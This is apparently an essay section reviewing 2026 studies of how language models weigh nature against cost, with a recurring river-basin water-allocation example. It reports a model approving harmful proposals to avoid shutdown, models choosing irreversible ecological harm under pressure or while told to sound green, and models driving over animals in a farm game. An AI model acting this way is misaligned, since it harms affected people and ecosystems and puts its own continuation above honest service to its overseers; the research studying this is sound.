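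One possible explanation is that a model gives up nothing of its own when it pays. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that models acting as travel assistants also tended to pay more than people would. Examples of expensive past choices raised the amount, and telling the model that the user was a student lowered it. Jaung's models may therefore have tended to overpay in general, rather than valuing nature especially highly. That tendency would still harm the basin's farmers, because the model would be overspending their profit.

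Another test measured how useful language models expect nature to be as a source of engineering ideas. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, asked ten models to estimate the chance that different sources of ideas would solve each of 50 engineering problems. For a lightweight material, the biological sources included a mantis shrimp's club and the synthetic ones included computer simulation. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 rated biological sources 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than synthetic ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rated them 14 points less likely. Three of the ten models clearly favoured biology.

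Northen and Wang then trained a small Llama model on scientific articles about biological solutions, which reduced its bias towards synthetic sources from 14 points to 1. They hope that models that rate biology highly will be more likely to preserve living systems. But this test measures an instrumental value, biology's usefulness as a source of solutions. A model could rate the mantis shrimp's club as useful and the basin's fish as useless.

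### Paying to spare an animal

Models that express concern for nature may not act on it when that means giving something up. In *HarvestBench* (2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues had nine models direct tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel. The tractors had enough fuel to spare every animal. All the models showed they could steer around obstacles by avoiding rocks, which damaged the tractor.

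One version of the instructions said that the team's score depended on crops delivered and teamwork. Another version added morality without defining it. The table shows how often five of the models chose to drive over an animal.

| Model | Morality counts | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
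| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

When the prompt included a line saying that morality counted, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was a living creature and that a moral agent would avoid hurting it. Without that line, it described a pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

Ordinary operating instructions could weaken the effect of the moral instruction. Adding four points about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3 per cent to 18 per cent. The share also rose with the fuel needed to go around an animal, from 17 per cent at 1 unit to 39 per cent at 8 units.

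In Brazilek and colleagues' game, all nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) examined models' moral judgements and found that they favoured farmed animals least. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models in their game spared farm animals partly because they were valuable property. If so, models would be less likely to spare the basin's fish, which nobody owns.

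A specific instruction worked much better than a general appeal to morality. When the researchers told the models that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 19 per cent to 0.6 per cent and Haiku's from 7.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The game is about individual animals, not ecosystems, but the result suggests that the basin's authority should name the fish in its instructions instead of relying on the model's moral judgement.

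### Pressure to cause irreversible harm

In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), Northen and Wang tested whether models would protect living systems under pressure. They gave each model 40 scenarios at six levels of pressure. Every scenario had an option that was good for everyone involved and another that caused irreversible harm for a short-term gain. Their main results use the 22 scenarios they classed as irreversible.

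The researchers gave three copies of an open model, Qwen3-30B, different amounts of further training. The training text described how people, living systems and AI depend on one another, and drew partly on World Bank evaluations of real projects. The table shows how many times out of 22 each version chose irreversible harm.

| Pressure on the model | No further training | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
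|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one measure counts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A threat to shut the model down | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An order to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Without further training, the model never chose irreversible harm when there was no pressure, but it did in 77 per cent of scenarios under the highest pressure. Light training cut this to 4.5 per cent. All versions of the model went ahead in 16 other cases where action was right, such as controlling crop pests, so the training didn't make it refuse everything.

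These figures come from a test that required a very short answer. When the models could reason in writing first, the untrained version chose harm in 18 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 91 per cent at the highest pressure level. The lightly trained version still never chose harm without pressure, but its rate at the highest level rose to 32 per cent. About half of these written answers reached the length limit before giving a final choice, so the researchers had to obtain it separately.

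Northen and Wang had expected heavier training to work better, but it worked less well in the written test too. They trained only one model at each level, so the order could be due to chance. They gave each model a failure score from 0 (never choosing harm) to 1 (always choosing it). Updating the software that ran the untrained model was enough to lower its score from 0.250 to 0.196. The three trained versions scored between 0.004 and 0.086, so the benefit of training is much clearer than the differences between amounts of training.

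The deployer's instructions can matter even more. Northen and Wang told the models to use warm language about sustainability but base their decisions on short-term business results. The untrained model then chose harm in 91 per cent of scenarios even without pressure. Its failure score rose to 0.973, while the lightly trained version's rose only to 0.068.

Across 21 deployed models, the failure score ranged from 0 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0. Eleven models gave usable ratings of their own concern for people, nature and AI, and for six of them these ratings differed greatly from their choices.

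A score of 0 means only that a model didn't fail in 22 scenarios at six levels of pressure. Northen and Wang ran each model once and kept the scenarios private so that developers couldn't train on them. AI systems wrote the scenarios under human direction, and the researchers used Claude models throughout the project. They acknowledge that this may have favoured other Claude models. They also promote the kind of training they were testing, so it would be valuable for another group to replicate the study with new scenarios.

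### Training a model to see nature as useful

Northen and Wang describe the training in a companion paper, *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026). The training text covers documented cases of people depending on ecosystems, the value of keeping options open, and ways AI could benefit from biology, for example by finding new materials and algorithms. It doesn't include the claim that nature is valuable for its own sake.

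They trained five open models this way. In a test where the model divided a quota between a harmful and a harmless source, Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 before training and none afterwards. But in the multiple-choice test, the trained model still chose irreversible harm in 14 of 22 scenarios at each of the two highest levels of pressure, so a designer who ran only the first test would have missed these failures.

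Text in the same style but without the ecological content did not improve a smaller model, which suggests that the improvement came from the subject matter.

In another test, which resembles work a company might give a model, the model assessed 47 development proposals without anyone pointing out the ecological harm. When threatened with shutdown, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B approved most of the harmful proposals and wrote in its memo that it did so to avoid being shut down. The trained version rejected most of them. When the researchers added an instruction to make the projects sound green, trained models still rejected about half.

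Northen and Wang argue that preserving biological systems is "*instrumentally* rational for the agent", because it keeps more possible solutions available. This gives an AI a reason to protect nature even if it pursues its own goals. But the reason has the same weakness as the town's reason for keeping its marsh. AI systems have less reason to preserve living things if they learn to design better materials without studying them.

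The arguments about human welfare would remain. Northen and Wang included them partly because critics worried that their earlier approach could teach models to put nature above people. They also removed material that presented human absence or deprivation as good, and a model fails one of their tests if it gives people too little food.

### Keeping two goals in balance

An allocation can also go wrong without any pressure, because a model has to repeat it many times. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step the model could see its earlier actions and a separate score for each goal.

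In one task, the model divided 10 units between two goals at each step, and each goal gained less from extra units as its total grew. In one run, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, but by the sixth step it was giving everything to the second goal. It did so until the end, although its instructions required balance. The final totals were 125 and 1,105. This earned about 30 per cent less under the task's formula than an even division would have, before a penalty for imbalance.

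Another task was to keep two quantities close to 100. GPT-4o mini managed this at first, but in one run it pushed one quantity to about 11,000. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control.

The models also had trouble harvesting a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was taking 2, 3 and 4 units in turn from a full stock that could have supplied 5 at every step.

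If the basin's model drifted in the same way, it could balance the farms and the wetland for a few months and then send all the water to the farms. The authority could prevent this with ordinary software that rejects any plan leaving the wetland less than 40 units.

The latest version of *BioBlue* suggests, as a possible explanation, that models increasingly copy the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the original instructions. It does not explain why this happens only when there are several goals.

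Both models date from 2024, and Three Laws, the group behind the research, first published the results in March 2025. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so they may drift less. The group's list of posts up to July 2026 includes no repeat of the tests on newer models.

More recent studies of shared resources still find failures. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents harvested a renewable resource for 120 rounds, ten times the usual length of the game. The agents exhausted it early under two of the three methods compared. In one collapse the study describes, they took almost exactly the sustainable amount in ordinary rounds, then divided up nearly the whole stock in a single round. One such round would be enough to destroy the basin's fish, however good the average allocation was. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse of a shared energy reserve by four agents as a failure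 of coordination.

### Do the models value nature for its own sake?

Researchers could test whether a model values the marsh terminally by telling it that the marsh is no longer useful, because a treatment plant and flood walls now provide all its water treatment and flood protection, and nobody fishes there or visits. A model that valued only the marsh's services would then leave it no water, while one that also valued each unit of wetland water at 5 for its own sake would leave 50 units.

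The tests above distinguish these two models less clearly. In Northen and Wang's main scenarios, one option is good for people, nature and AI together, so a model that cared only about people could choose it every time. In another 64 scenarios, helping one of the three could harm another, which is closer to the conflict in the basin. The lightly trained model failed, by their count, in 31 per cent of these scenarios at most levels of pressure and in 37.5 per cent at the highest, but the results don't show whether it sacrificed people or nature.

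Jaung's finding about existence value comes closer, because existence value doesn't depend on use. But a model that has learned from people's writing about nature may repeat their views in a survey without acting on them in other tasks. A model's apparent values can also change easily. In the farm game, removing one line about morality made several models drive over almost every animal.

Even the test with the treatment plant would leave some doubt, because a model that had learned about unknown future uses might keep the marsh in case it became useful later. Researchers would have to rule out future uses as well, and the model might still act as if they were possible.

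The authority may not need to settle this before using a model. A model that consistently protects the fish only for people's sake is better for the fish than one that values it for its own sake but stops protecting it when a manager sets a target.

### Who pays for a model's values

A model that values nature highly can harm people who depend on natural resources. Jaung warns that strict conservation could fall hardest on small-scale fishers, farmers and forest communities. For example, closing a fishing ground may help the fish recover but devastate families who live off the catch.

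Suppose a language model sets the price of the basin's wetland water at 8 per unit, although its services are worth only 3. The optimiser then leaves the wetland 80 units instead of 30. Farm profit falls from 455 to 180, while the town gains 150 in services, so the people of the basin are 125 worse off overall. The fish needs only 40 units to survive, so the other 40 cost the farmers 240 without helping it.

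Jaung suggests that the models' high prices may reflect attitudes common in wealthy societies. Applying those prices everywhere could impose these attitudes on people who had no say in them. The models overshot people's own values most in Western countries, which complicates this worry. But a smaller error can still do more harm where people are poor and have no other source of food or income.

A model that values nature less wouldn't necessarily be fairer. Poor people often depend directly on ecosystems, and such a model might let a large farm drain a marsh where other families fish. Fairness depends on who gains and who loses, and neither a price nor a limit on wetland water reflects that.

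Published principles offer little help with particular cases. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Ai and sustainability* (2025) describes the Earth alignment principle, which calls for protecting biodiversity and for fair access to sustainability tools but doesn't settle how much income the farmers should lose.

A model's values may matter less when people make the final decision. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) built an assistant to represent Portugal's Tagus Estuary and had people use it while choosing a site for a university campus. Compared with a human-centred assistant, it led people to reflect more on the environment when explaining their choices, but it didn't significantly change the choices. The study tested only one hypothetical decision, and people might defer more to a model they used every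 day.

In the basin, the authority could protect the fish without leaving the farmers worse off. The farmers lose 35 when the wetland keeps 40 units instead of 30. The town could pay them 30 for the extra services it receives, and a conservation fund could add the other 5.
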